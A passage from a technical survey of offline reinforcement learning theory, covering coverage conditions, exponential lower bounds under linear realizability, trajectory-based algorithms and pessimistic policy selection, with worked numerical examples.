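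Jia and colleagues restore the difficulty by modifying the process so that its trajectories contain little more than independent tuples. They replace each step except the last with K copies. The first K−1 copies have no rewards. In these copies, the action of π_e leaves the state unchanged, while another action replaces the state with a fresh draw from the original logging policy's state distribution at that step. The new logging policy tosses a coin to choose between these two actions. The K-th copy has the original rewards and transitions, and there the new policy acts like the original logging policy.

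With probability 1 − 2^(−(K−1)), the coin tosses for a step lead to at least one fresh draw. The state that enters the K-th copy is then independent of everything earlier in the episode, so the learner can't tell from the trajectory what happens over two consecutive original steps. The policy π_e never triggers a fresh draw, so its return is unchanged. The learner's two functions extend to the copies, and C grows by at most a factor of HK.

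Given enough tuples from the original problem, the proof constructs artificial trajectories for the modified one. The construction simulates the coin tosses, takes the state of an unused tuple whenever a fresh draw is due, and uses the last such tuple's action, reward and next state in the K-th copy. If every step has at least one fresh draw, the result has exactly the distribution of a real trajectory. An algorithm that could evaluate π_e from a small number of trajectories could therefore also do so from a small number of tuples, which the lower bound for tuples rules out.

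With K of order H, the modified problem has a concentrability coefficient of order H⁵ and still requires a number of trajectories exponential in H. Its episodes have about H² steps, so the required number of trajectories is exponential in the square root of the episode length and grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

The theorem covers only the evaluation of a given policy and leaves open whether trajectories are enough to find a good one. It also assumes realizability only for π_e, so it does not rule out positive results that require F to contain the Q-function of every policy.

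## Linear value functions: coverage of feature directions and the use of complete trajectories

The concentrability coefficient compares probabilities at each state-action pair and ignores the function class. Bounding it can require more coverage than necessary, because data on some pairs may determine a function's values on others. In a linear class, f(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ, where φ(s,a) is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown parameter vector. The values of f at d pairs with linearly independent feature vectors determine f everywhere.

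### Coverage relative to the function class

In the bound for evaluating a policy π, concentrability is needed only to move the Bellman error of the learned function from μ to d^π. Jiang and Xie therefore replace the density ratio with the largest factor by which the squared error can grow for any function in F:

C_sq = max_{f∈F} E_{d^π}[ (f − T^π f)² ] / E_μ[ (f − T^π f)² ]

The estimated return depends only on the average Bellman error under d^π, where positive and negative errors can cancel. This allows a smaller coefficient:

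C_avg = max_{f∈F} ( E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] )² / E_μ[ (f − T^π f)² ]

Either coefficient can replace C_π, the bound on the density ratio d^π/μ, in the earlier evaluation bound. C_avg is at most C_sq because the square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the squares. C_sq is at most C_π by the change-of-measure lemma.

If a linear class is complete for T^π, then every Bellman error is also linear, so f − T^π f = φ·u for some vector u. Its mean square under a distribution ν is uᵀΛ_ν u, where Λ_ν = E_ν[φφᵀ] is the feature covariance matrix (without subtracting the mean). Writing Λ_π for the matrix under d^π and φ̄ for the mean feature vector E_{d^π}[φ], we get

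C_sq ≤ max_u ( uᵀΛ_π u ) / ( uᵀΛ_μ u )

C_avg ≤ φ̄ᵀ Λ_μ⁻¹ φ̄

The bound on C_avg follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (φ̄·u)² ≤ (φ̄ᵀΛ_μ⁻¹φ̄)·(uᵀΛ_μ u). C_sq is finite if the data contain every feature direction that the policy uses, and C_avg is finite if they contain just the direction of the mean feature vector.

C_sq and C_avg can both be finite when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose the state is a number x and the features are 1 and x, so that every f is a straight line. The starting state and every next state are −1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reward is (x+1)/3. The class is complete because T^π f is also a straight line. The log contains only x = 0 and x = 1, equally often. The policy never visits these states, so the density ratio is infinite, but C_sq = 9 and C_avg = 1. For example, a line that is off by −e at x = 0 and by e at x = 1 is off by −3e at x = −1 and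 by 3e at x = 2. Its mean squared error is nine times as large on the policy's states as on the logged states, while its average error is zero on both.

A small C_avg guarantees an accurate estimate of the return, but, as Jiang and Xie point out, the learned function may still be wrong at individual states. The example also illustrates this limitation.

Che defines a simpler condition, feature coverage, which doesn't depend on the policy. It is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue λ of Λ_μ. If feature vectors have length at most 1, both matrix bounds are at most 1/λ for every policy. The d eigenvalues of Λ_μ add up to the mean squared length of φ, which is then at most 1, so λ can't exceed 1/d.

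In linear regression, feature coverage and realizability are enough for accurate predictions everywhere. With λ = 1/d, the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters is at most d times the mean squared error on the data. The prediction error at any input, even one absent from the data, is therefore at most √d times the root-mean-square error.

### An exponential lower bound with the best feature coverage

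Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that these conditions are not enough over several time steps. Even if the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features and λ = 1/d at each of H steps, for every algorithm there is a process in which estimating a policy's return to within a constant, with probability 0.9, takes on the order of (d/2)^H tuples. The process has only on the order of d·H states and two actions.

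A simplified version with one action shows the mechanism. Each step has d basis states, whose feature vectors are the unit vectors e_1, …, e_d, and one mixed state, whose feature vector (e_1 + … + e_d)/√d also has length 1. Every state leads to the mixed state of the next step. Basis states give no reward until the last step, where they give +1 or −1 with mean r. The log contains each step's basis states equally often, so λ = 1/d, but it contains no mixed states.

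At the last step, each basis state has value r, so linearity requires the mixed state to have value d·r/√d = √d·r. One step earlier, each basis state leads to that mixed state and has value √d·r, so by linearity the mixed state at that step must have value d·r. Rewards in the mixed states make up the difference. Each step back multiplies the values by √d, and the mixed state at the first step, where episodes begin, has value d^{H/2}·r.

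With 4 features and 20 steps, there are 100 states and d^{H/2} is 2^20. If r is either 0 or 2^−20, the policy's return is either 0 or 1. In the logged data, the two cases differ only in the mean reward at the last step, which is either zero or about one in a million. Telling these apart takes on the order of 4^20, or about 10^12, rewards.

In fitted Q-evaluation, an error in a mixed state's estimated value enters the labels of all four basis states at the previous step. The error in that step's mixed-state estimate is half the sum of these four equal errors, so the error doubles at every step. Wang and colleagues call this geometric error amplification. Their second construction, with random transitions and deterministic rewards, shows that errors in estimating transitions can grow in the same way.

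The result extends to finding a good policy. If the learner must first choose between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard process, it needs to know whether the process is worth more than 0.5 to choose well.

### When the Bellman equation loses a direction

In discounted problems, even unlimited data may not determine the value. Amortila, Jiang and Xie showed this in 2020 with a variant of the construction that has two states and a single feature. An entry state leads without reward to a loop state, which gives reward r at every step. The loop state has value r/(1−γ), and the entry state has value γr/(1−γ). If the feature is 1 in the loop state and γ in the entry state, the value function is linear with θ = r/(1−γ).

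The log contains only the entry state. For γ = 0.9, feature coverage is 0.81, close to the largest possible value of 1. But the Bellman equation at the entry state is γθ = 0 + γθ, which holds for every θ. The entry state's value could be 0 or 9, and the learner could not determine which from any amount of data from that state.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a better data distribution would avoid such failures. In the analysis, someone who knows the whole family of possible problems chooses which state-action pairs to log, and the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities at each. In discounted problems, the number of logged pairs must still grow roughly as (1/(1−γ))^d in the worst case. This holds even when every policy's Q-function is linear, if the logged pairs don't have to come from running policies.

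The reason is visible in the system of equations that the log provides. Let the rows of Φ be the features of the logged pairs, and the rows of Φ⁺ those of the pairs that follow. The parameters must satisfy

(Φ − γΦ⁺)θ = r

where r is now the vector of logged rewards. The rows of Φ may point in every direction while the rows of Φ − γΦ⁺ do not. In the two-state example, Φ is γ and Φ⁺ is 1, so the difference is zero.

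A sketch shows why many pairs are needed. Let the Q-function be c·(φ·w), where c is 1 or −1 and w is a unit vector that the designer of the log doesn't know. A logged pair whose features satisfy |φ·w| ≤ γ can lead without reward to a pair with features (φ·w/γ)·w, which have length at most 1. The Bellman equation then holds for both values of c, so c can't be determined from that logged pair. For γ = 0.9, c can be determined only from pairs whose features lie within about 26 degrees of w or −w. With 20 features, each logged pair is that close for about one in 36 million possible directions w, so a log that works for every w needs at least 36 million pairs.

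An online learner could identify w from the transitions and try a pair in that direction next, but an offline learner sees the transitions only after all the pairs have been chosen. Zanette also notes that the difficulty disappears with a fixed number H of steps, because a learner with exact feedback on d well-chosen pairs per step can compute all the value functions by working backwards from the last step. The bound of Wang and colleagues therefore depends on sampling noise, while Zanette's does not.

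### Why these are failures of under-coverage

In these examples, the log contains all feature directions but omits pairs that matter for the policy's value. The log in the simplified construction contains no mixed states, and the log in the two-state process omits the loop state, so C is infinite in both. Tkachuk and colleagues point out that C would exceed the number of states in Zanette's setting. Zanette notes that the earlier constructions are small enough for a uniform log to make them easy. In the counterexample of Foster and colleagues, by contrast, concentrability holds and the difficulty comes from over-coverage.

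Feature coverage can make up for missing state-action pairs only if the class is complete. The two matrix bounds assume that Bellman errors are linear, which is generally false without completeness. In the two-state process, the Bellman error at the entry state is zero for every θ, while at the loop state it is (1−γ)θ − r. The true C_sq is therefore infinite, although the ratio of feature covariances is at most 1/γ², or about 1.23.

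### LSTDQ: an exception for policy evaluation

One method can succeed with realizability alone, provided that a certain matrix is well-conditioned. Least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ) multiplies the Bellman equation for π by the feature vector and averages over the data:

A θ = b, where A = E_μ[ φ(s,a) ( φ(s,a) − γφ(s',π) )ᵀ ] and b = E_μ[ φ(s,a) r ]

If Q^π = φ·θ*, then θ* solves this system, and it is the only solution if A is invertible. The learner replaces both expectations with averages over the log. It needs only one next state per state-action pair, because the next state enters the equations linearly rather than inside a square.

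Let σ be the smallest singular value of A, which measures how close A is to being singular. At θ*, the two sides of the estimated system differ by an average of n independent terms with mean zero, each of length at most V_max. This average is of order V_max/√n. Once the log is large enough for the estimate of A to be accurate, the error in the parameters is therefore of order

V_max / ( σ·√n )

If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the same bound applies to the predicted value of every state-action pair, so the guarantee holds without completeness or a bounded density ratio.

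Neither feature coverage nor concentrability ensures that σ is large. In the two-state process with one logged state, A = γ(γ − γ) = 0. In the simplified construction with 4 features and 20 steps, the combined matrix for all steps is invertible, but its smallest singular value is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the counterexample of Foster and colleagues, A is singular despite full concentrability, because both candidate functions satisfy the equations.

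LSTDQ also works in the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, where fitted iteration diverges. In that example A = (5 − 6γ)/2, so LSTDQ fails only at γ = 5/6, where A is zero.

Jiang and Xie note that the minimax method with a linear class F has the same solution as LSTDQ. When F is also the helper class, the method's criterion is zero exactly when the Bellman error is uncorrelated with every feature, which is the condition in the system above.

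### Skipping states where the choice hardly matters

Learning a policy under concentrability but without completeness requires additional information, which Tkachuk and colleagues get from complete trajectories. They assume that a single policy generated the data, that the data satisfy concentrability, and that the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features.

Bellman updates can fail to be linear under these assumptions because of states where all actions have nearly the same value. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* gives a small example. In one state, the action "up" gives a reward of 1, while "down" gives 0.5 and leads to a state whose actions all have value 0.5. Both "up" and "down" have value 1 under every policy, so a single feature equal to 1 for both is enough to represent their values. But applying the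 Bellman operator to the zero function gives 1 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", which no function of that feature can represent.

The learner can solve this problem by skipping the state after "down", which means following the logged trajectory through that state and using the actual reward of 0.5 instead of an estimate. Both labels are then 1.

Skipping is necessary only where the choice of action matters little. The range of a state is the largest difference between the values of two actions there, over all policies that might follow. Suppose every possible next state has a range of at least α and, for simplicity, that the same later policy gives a difference of at least α at all of them. Two policies that both continue with this later policy, but choose actions at the next state s' with different probabilities, can then differ in value at s' by any amount up to α. They can therefore be chosen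 to differ by (α/H)·f(s') for any function f with values between 0 and H. Both Q-functions are linear in φ, so their difference at the current state-action pair (s,a), which is (α/H)·E[f(s')|s,a], is also linear in φ.

The Bellman update of any f is therefore linear when the learner skips all states with a range below α. The norm of the parameter vector may grow by a factor of order H/α, but the number of features does not change. Following the logging policy's actions in the skipped states loses at most α per step, or Hα in total.

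After skipping, the label for a pair at step h is

r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_{τ−1} + f(s_τ)

where τ is the first later step whose state the learner doesn't skip. A separate tuple ends after a single transition, so it can't supply this sum.

The learner doesn't know the range of each state, but Tkachuk and colleagues show that on the order of H·d² numbers, up to logarithmic factors, describe the range closely enough. Their method considers every possible choice of these numbers and rejects any choice for which the remaining candidate value functions still differ substantially on the logged data. Of the choices that remain, it selects the one with the highest estimated return. With high probability the correct choice is not rejected, so this estimate is at least close to the optimal return. Because the remaining estimates are accurate, the greedy policy achieves nearly the estimated return.

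Selecting the choice with the highest estimated value doesn't work for evaluating a given policy, because that policy's value need not be the largest. The later paper on policy evaluation looks for a choice under which skipping hardly changes the policy's value. By the performance-difference lemma, this change depends on the difference in estimated value between the policy's actions and the skipping policy's actions, which the learner can average over the logged data. The learner must know the logging policy's action probabilities to do this, but not to find a good policy.

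Neither method comes with a computationally efficient implementation. The set of surviving choices is not convex, and Tkachuk and colleagues left open whether any efficient algorithm exists.

### One convex regression per time step

*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding a good policy under the same assumptions. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and solves a single convex regression at each step, so it does not need to search over ways of skipping.

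Suppose the algorithm has fitted values q̂(s,a) at some step, and let W(s) bound their error for all actions in state s. Its rule for that state is:

- if the largest and smallest fitted values differ by less than 2W(s), skip the state;
- otherwise, stop there and use the value v(s) = max_a q̂(s,a) − W(s).

The labels for earlier steps are stopped returns. Each is the sum of the logged rewards until the trajectory reaches a state that the algorithm doesn't skip, plus v for that state. If the trajectory never reaches such a state, the label is the sum of the remaining rewards.

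For example, suppose W = 1 and two actions have fitted values of 6 and 3. These differ by 3, so the algorithm stops and uses v = 5. The first action's true value is between 5 and 7 and the second's is between 2 and 4, so 5 must lie between the two true values. If they are 6.5 and 2.5, then choosing the better action with probability 0.625 gives an expected value of exactly 5. If the fitted values were 6 and 5, the algorithm would skip the state.

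In every state where the algorithm stops, some random mixture of actions therefore has exactly the value v(s). Zheng uses the term "witness" for the policy that follows these mixtures in those states and the logging policy in the skipped ones. The mean of a stopped return is exactly the witness's Q-function. All-policy realizability makes this function linear, so the regression at each step is well-specified even if the class is incomplete.

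The algorithm never computes the witness; only the proof uses it, to show that errors do not compound. In the construction of Wang and colleagues, an error at one step makes the labels at the previous step wrong, and the error grows as it propagates backward. Here, an estimation error changes which witness the labels correspond to, but the labels remain correct for that witness as long as the error stays within W.

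In a state where the algorithm stops, the witness's action mixture is worth at most 2W(s) less than the best action. In a skipped state, the fitted values differ by less than 2W(s), so the true values differ by less than 4W(s). The greedy action can be up to 2W(s) worse than the best one. Summing over H steps, the total loss of the final greedy policy is at most 6H times the largest average of W(s) that any policy produces at a step.

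The bound W(s) depends on how well the log covers the features of the actions in s. Its average over the log is small, and concentrability keeps its average small under every other policy. W(s) can be very large in rarely visited states, but the proof caps it at H there, since no return exceeds H.

The table compares the sample sizes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column assumes C = 40, d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 2, a tenth of the largest possible return.

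| Result | Trajectories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tkachuk and colleagues, finding a policy | C⁴d⁴H⁷/ε² | 8 × 10^18 |
| *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, finding a policy | C³d³H⁷/ε² | 2 × 10^16 |
| The same paper, evaluating a policy | C⁵d³H⁷/ε² | 3 × 10^19 |
| Zheng, finding a policy | C·d²·H⁷/ε² | 1 × 10^12 |

Zheng gives an explicit formula for the sample size, which the table simplifies. The formula has large constants (one factor is 8,192), so the result describes polynomial growth rather than practical sample sizes. Zheng also proves that the 1/ε² dependence is unavoidable.

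A variant of the algorithm replaces concentrability with the weaker condition that uᵀΛ_π u ≤ C·uᵀΛ_μ u for every policy, every step and every vector u. This is coverage of feature directions, as in the matrix bound on C_sq, but now without completeness. If B bounds the length of the parameter vectors, the variant needs on the order of

C·d·H³·(B² + d·H²) / ε²

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. In the main result, B enters only through its logarithm. The variant also tolerates Q-functions that are linear only to within η, at an additional loss of at most 54·H·√(Cd)·η. With C = 40, d = 10 and H = 20, an η of 0.0001 adds about 2.2.

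This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, although their feature coverage satisfies the condition with C = d. Their data consist of separate tuples from a distribution that no policy produces. In the simplified construction, every complete trajectory passes through mixed states and includes their rewards, so the return can be read directly from those rewards.

Both algorithms for finding a policy still require all the trajectories to come from a single policy. Tkachuk and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments no single policy may cover everything well, and their result doesn't immediately apply to data collected by several policies.

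### Why the negative results for trajectories still hold

Jia and colleagues' lower bound for evaluation from trajectories applies even to linear classes, because their two functions lie in a linear class with two features. But realizability holds only for the evaluated policy, so the Q-functions of other policies, including the logging policy, may lie outside the class. When they do, the mean of a stopped return is no longer linear, and the regression has the wrong target. Liu and colleagues proved a corresponding negative result for finding a policy when the class is known only to contain Q*.

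All-policy realizability removes this obstacle, but the positive results also use linearity. The algorithms must calculate how uncertain an estimate is in states that the log may not contain, and they do this from the features. A general function class has no comparable formula.

For a finite class of N functions that contains every Q^π, the learner can use the functions, suitably rescaled, as features. The linear results then apply with d = N. The resulting bound is polynomial in N rather than in log N, so it is useful for small classes but weak for large ones. The paper on policy evaluation lists general classes with all-policy realizability as intractable even with trajectories, citing theorems by Foster and colleagues. However, those theorems concern separate tuples, so they do not rule out a bound in log N for trajectories.

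## Single-policy concentrability: data that cover only a good policy

Most of the guarantees so far require the log to cover every policy, or at least every policy the learner might output. A skilled doctor's records don't meet this requirement, because they contain few treatments that the doctor considers bad. They may still contain everything a learner needs to treat patients as well as the doctor does.

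Single-policy concentrability requires coverage of only one comparison policy π. Its coefficient is

C_π = max_{s,a} d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

and C* is the coefficient of an optimal policy. C_π never exceeds C, and it equals 1 exactly when μ is the occupancy of π. If C* = 1, the log records an optimal policy at work, and the learner can simply copy the logged actions, which is called imitation learning.

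The two coefficients can differ greatly, as in the earlier bandit with one rarely tried action. If the log contains the better action 999 times and the worse one once, C* is 1.001 but C is 1,000, and picking the action with the higher average is still unreliable.

### Why a lower bound is enough

Pessimism solves this problem. Suppose the learner can compute a number J⁻(π) for every candidate policy such that J⁻(π) ≤ J(π), and let π̂ be the policy with the largest J⁻. Then for any comparison policy π,

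J(π) − J(π̂)

≤ J(π) − J⁻(π̂)

≤ J(π) − J⁻(π)

The first inequality holds because J⁻(π̂) is a lower bound on J(π̂), and the second because π̂ maximises J⁻. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the comparison policy. Uncertainty about other policies doesn't matter, because it can only lower their scores. Jiang and Xie point out that π need not be optimal. Even if the log covers the best policy poorly, the learner still competes with every policy that the log covers well.

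In the bandit, the learner can subtract √(2·log(4|A|/δ)/N_a) from the average reward of action a, where N_a is the number of times a appears in the log. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.10 for the better action and 3.19 for the worse one. The learner now picks the worse action only if its single reward is more than about four standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 2 in 100,000. For N independent draws from μ, with N at least 8C*·log(2/δ), Chen and colleagues bound the loss by 4·√(C*·log(4|A|/δ)/N), and the learner doesn't need to know C*.

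Pessimism is not always the best rule. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this for bandits with C* < 2, where the best action is expected to make up more than half of the log. Choosing the most frequent action then fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N. If the best action has an 80% share, this probability is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 samples. The pessimistic rule can't match this rate for C* < 2 and also be optimal for larger C* unless the case is known in advance. With at least two contexts, however, the same pessimistic method is optimal for every C*, up to logarithmic factors.

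### Problems with few states

With several time steps, the learner can build the penalty into value iteration. It repeats the update

Q(s,a) ← max{ 0, R(s,a) + γ·V̄(s,a) − b(s,a) }

where V̄(s,a) is the average of max_a' Q(s',a') over the logged next states of (s,a), and the penalty b(s,a) shrinks as the pair appears more often. In the clinic with a log of constant treatment, the pair (ill, wait) never appears. It receives the maximal penalty and a value of 0, so with enough data on treatment the learned policy treats ill patients.

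Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that a method of this kind needs at most on the order of

|S| · C* / ( (1−γ)⁵ · ε² )

samples, up to logarithmic factors, unless C* is within 1/N of 1, where the loss shrinks even faster. The optimal bound of Li, Shi and colleagues has a power of three instead of five, which saves a factor of 100 for γ = 0.9. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes. The penalty now depends on the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of its largest possible range, and each round reuses the whole log instead of a fresh part of it. The proof must then handle the dependence between the estimated transitions and the estimated values. The sharper bound holds for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), so the guarantee doesn't first require a large minimum sample size.

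A log of good decisions can be more useful than a simulator that the learner samples uniformly. Learning from the simulator takes on the order of |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, and a log with C* close to 1 reduces this by a factor of about |A|. For a uniform log, C* can be as large as |S||A|, which makes the offline bound look far worse than the simulator's. Chen and colleagues note that the definition of C* can use the smaller of d*(s,a) and 1/|S| in place of d*(s,a), the occupancy of the optimal policy. The coefficient of a uniform log is then at most |A|, and the two bounds agree.

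### Version-space pessimism

Count-based penalties are useless in a large state space, where nearly every count is 0 or 1. The learner could instead subtract the policy-evaluation error bound from each estimated return, but that bound contains C_π. Jiang and Xie point out that the learner can't compute C_π without knowing which states π visits. In a bandit, the learner can compute it, because C_π is the inverse of the action's frequency in the data.

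Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing C_π. Their learner has a function class F and a class Π of candidate policies. For each π in Π, it does the following:

1. Score every f in F by its estimated mean squared Bellman error for π. This is the score from the minimax method, with F as its own helper class and labels r + γf(s',π).
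2. Keep every f whose score is at most a threshold ε_0 of order V_max²·log(|F||Π|/δ)/n. These functions form the version space of π.
3. Let J⁻(π) be the smallest value of E[f(s_0,π)] in the version space.

The learner then outputs the policy with the largest J⁻(π).

Suppose the clinic's log contains unlimited data from constant treatment, and F contains every function with values between 0 and 10. The function that assigns 10 to waiting, 9 to treating an ill patient and 10 to treating a well patient has zero Bellman error on the whole log. A learner that minimises the Bellman error may select this function, whose greedy policy leaves every patient ill. Version-space pessimism instead evaluates constant treatment and constant waiting separately. For constant treatment, the log determines the value from the ill state, so J⁻ = 7.5. For constant waiting, the version space contains functions that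 give an ill patient any value from 0 to 10, so J⁻ = 0. The learner therefore chooses treatment.

With probability at least 1−δ, the output satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V_max/(1−γ) · √( C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

for a constant c and any comparison policy π in Π that meets the conditions below. Apart from the constant and log|Π|, this is the earlier bound with C_π in place of C. If Π consists of the greedy policies of F, then log|Π| is at most log|F|.

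The proof needs two facts about J⁻. First, J⁻(π) must be a lower bound on J(π) for every candidate policy π, which holds if Q^π stays in the version space of π. This requires Q^π ∈ F for all π in Π, but not completeness, because T^π maps Q^π to itself. Second, J⁻(π) must be close to J(π) for the comparison policy π. If F is complete for T^π, every function in that policy's version space has a mean squared Bellman error of at most 2ε_0 under μ. The identity that relates Bellman errors to returns then gives J(π) − J⁻(π) ≤ √(2C_π·ε_0)/(1−γ).

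Xie and colleagues assumed completeness for all candidate policies, but Jiang and Xie observe that assuming it for the comparison policy is enough. If completeness fails for another policy, bad functions may remain in the version space, but they can only lower J⁻.

If the log comes from running a policy π_D in Π, then π_D has a coefficient of 1. As long as F meets the two conditions, the learned policy is therefore never much worse than π_D, whatever else the log fails to cover. Xie and colleagues also allow for a comparison policy that the log covers only in part, in which case the bound has one term for the covered part and another for the rest. If the uncovered part has an occupancy of 0.001, with γ = 0.9 and V_max = 10, the second term is at most 0.001 × 19/0.1 = 0.19. It can be smaller, because it depends on how much the functions in the version space disagree there. The algorithm doesn't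 have to compute this split, which is used only in the proof.

Taking the minimum only at the starting state also avoids unnecessary pessimism. When a method subtracts a penalty at every state-action pair, the combined penalties may not match any single consistent value function. For linear classes with d features and few actions, Xie and colleagues' algorithm needs fewer samples, by a factor of order d, than the best earlier method based on such penalties.

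Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues also propose an iterative version. Each round finds a function with a low starting value and a low Bellman error for the current policy, then shifts probability towards actions with high values under this function. The final policy picks one round's policy at random for each episode. For linear classes, each round is a convex quadratic problem. However, the proven bound on the loss shrinks only as n^(−1/5) in general and n^(−1/3) for linear classes. Halving the general bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the exhaustive search.

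### When the class is only known to contain Q*

Many practical methods approximate only Q*. One of them is Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used algorithm that keeps the estimated values of unlogged actions low. For such methods the natural assumptions are Q* ∈ F, Bellman completeness and a small C*. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that these are not enough for any algorithm. In their four-function problems, mentioned earlier, a loss of at most ε requires at least on the order of

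(1/ε) · min{ √|S|, 1/Δ² }

samples. Δ is the smallest gap, over all states, between the values of the best and second-best actions. It can take any value from 0 to 1/4, and |S| can be arbitrarily large.

An episode has three steps. At the start, one of the actions u and v gives a mean reward of 1/2 and leads to a random state in a group W_A. The other gives 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in a group W_B. Each group has m states, and the learner doesn't know which states belong to which group. States in W_A lead without reward to a final state s_A, and those in W_B lead to s_B. There the learner chooses among x, y and z, whose rewards come in two versions:

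| Final state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A, first version | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_A, second version | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| s_B, first version | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| s_B, second version | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The best reward is 1 in both final states, so every state in W_A and W_B has value 1. At the start, Q* is 3/2 for one action and 3/2 + Δ for the other. The two possibilities for the start and two for the end give four Q-functions, which together form a complete class.

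The optimal policy takes the action worth 3/2 + Δ and then chooses z in s_B. The actions u and v appear equally often in the log, and z is the only action logged in the final states, so C* = 2. The learner can therefore use the function class and the log to determine Q* to within Δ at every logged state-action pair.

The learner cannot tell from this knowledge which first action is safe. The worse first action has value 3/2 only if the policy then chooses correctly between x and y in s_A, and the log contains neither. If the learner reaches s_A, it can choose z for a reward of 0 or guess between x and y for an average reward of −1/2. A learner that confuses two actions whose values differ by Δ therefore loses 1 + Δ, whereas in simpler problems it would lose only Δ.

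The learner can identify the better action in two ways. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Or it can wait for an intermediate state to recur in the log, as in the construction of Foster and colleagues, which takes on the order of √m samples. With n tuples from each step and m ≥ 4n², Liu and colleagues bound the expected loss from below by

(1+Δ)/2 · ( 1 − 6n²/m − 4√n·Δ )

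For m = 10^12, Δ = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. The factor 1/ε in the theorem comes from making this problem a rare part of a larger one, as Foster and colleagues also did.

With complete trajectories, the learner could see whether u or v leads to s_B. Liu and colleagues therefore add intermediate steps at which the logging policy often moves to a random state from either group, much as Jia and colleagues did for policy evaluation. The learner then needs a number of trajectories at least of order min{2^H, √|S|, 1/Δ²}/ε, divided by a polynomial in H.

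Version-space pessimism is consistent with this result because it requires F to contain the Q-functions of all candidate policies. Under a policy that always chooses z at the end, states in W_A have value 0 and states in W_B have value 1. F would have to contain this policy's Q-function for every possible division of the states into these groups, so log|F| would be of order |S|.

Linear classes are an exception. Golowich and Moitra (2024) proved that Q* ∈ F, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy suffice when F is linear. The four functions don't give a linear counterexample, because a linear class also contains their sums. Adding the two versions of the final rewards gives a function whose maximum is 0 in s_A and 2 in s_B. Its Bellman update differs between W_A and W_B, so a complete linear class would need more features as |S| grows.

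### Which kind of pessimism

A learner can make a bad decision even with a small set of plausible Q-functions if it misuses them. Methods based on Q* typically select the function with the lowest starting value and follow its greedy policy, which Liu and colleagues call value-centric pessimism. Policy-centric pessimism, which the version-space method uses, instead selects the policy with the best worst-case return.

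One of their examples has two actions. One plausible value function gives them values of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Value-centric pessimism selects the second function because its maximum, 0.51, is lower, and therefore takes the second action. If the first function is correct, this loses 1. Policy-centric pessimism takes the first action, which loses at most 0.02 under either function.

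A safe action may also not be greedy for any of the plausible value functions. Suppose there are three actions, and the two plausible functions give them values (1, 0, 0.99) and (0, 1, 0.99). The third action is only 0.01 worse than the best action under either function, but a learner that follows one function's greedy policy never takes it.

The difficulty is that a set of candidates for Q* doesn't determine the returns of other policies. Liu and colleagues therefore consider every model M whose optimal Q-function is in the set F_conf of functions still plausible after seeing the log. Let π_M be the optimal policy of M, and let D_M(f) be the square of the expected total Bellman error of f over an episode in which π_M acts in M. The learner chooses a probability distribution ρ over policies that attains the minimum in

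Dec = min_ρ max_M { J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[ J_M(π) ] − η · max_{f∈F_conf} D_M(f) }

where η > 0 is a weight. The last term reduces the importance of models whose optimal policies go where the plausible functions have large Bellman errors. The learner thus gives up some performance in models whose optimal policies the log covers poorly.

If Q* is in F_conf, the true model M* is one of those in the maximum. The expected loss is therefore at most

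Dec + η · Est, where Est = max_{f∈F_conf} D_{M*}(f)

The first term is the decision complexity, and Est is the estimation error. In the lower-bound construction, the plausible functions differ by at most Δ along the optimal policy's path, so D_M(f) ≤ Δ² for every model. If all four functions remain plausible, Dec is at least about 1/2 − ηΔ². Dec becomes small only if η is of order 1/Δ², which gives the estimation error a weight of order 1/Δ².

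### Conditions that bound each part

Liu and colleagues give three conditions that bound the decision complexity.

- **A value gap.** If the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every state, then Dec ≤ H²/(2ηΔ²) + η·Est. With the best choice of η, the total loss is at most 2H·√Est/Δ. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ to benefit from it.
- **A curved set of actions.** With continuous actions there is usually no gap, but it can be enough that the value falls quickly as the action moves away from the best one. If Q* is linear and the feature vectors of the actions form a sphere, for example, the loss in value is proportional to the squared distance from the best action's features. The total loss is then of order Est^(1/4), provided that actions with similar features also have similar values under other policies.
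- **Regularisation.** The return can include a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The optimal policy is then unique and changes smoothly with the Q-function. For small α, Dec is at most of order H⁸/(α⁴η). Combined with a suitable bound on Est, this gives a sample size of order 1/ε², where earlier work needed 1/ε⁴.

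Each of these can be combined with any of three conditions on the estimation error, Est. Under Bellman completeness with a helper class G, Est is at most of order H³·C*·log(|F||G|/δ)/n. If a second function class contains the density ratio of the optimal policy, Est has another bound of order 1/n.

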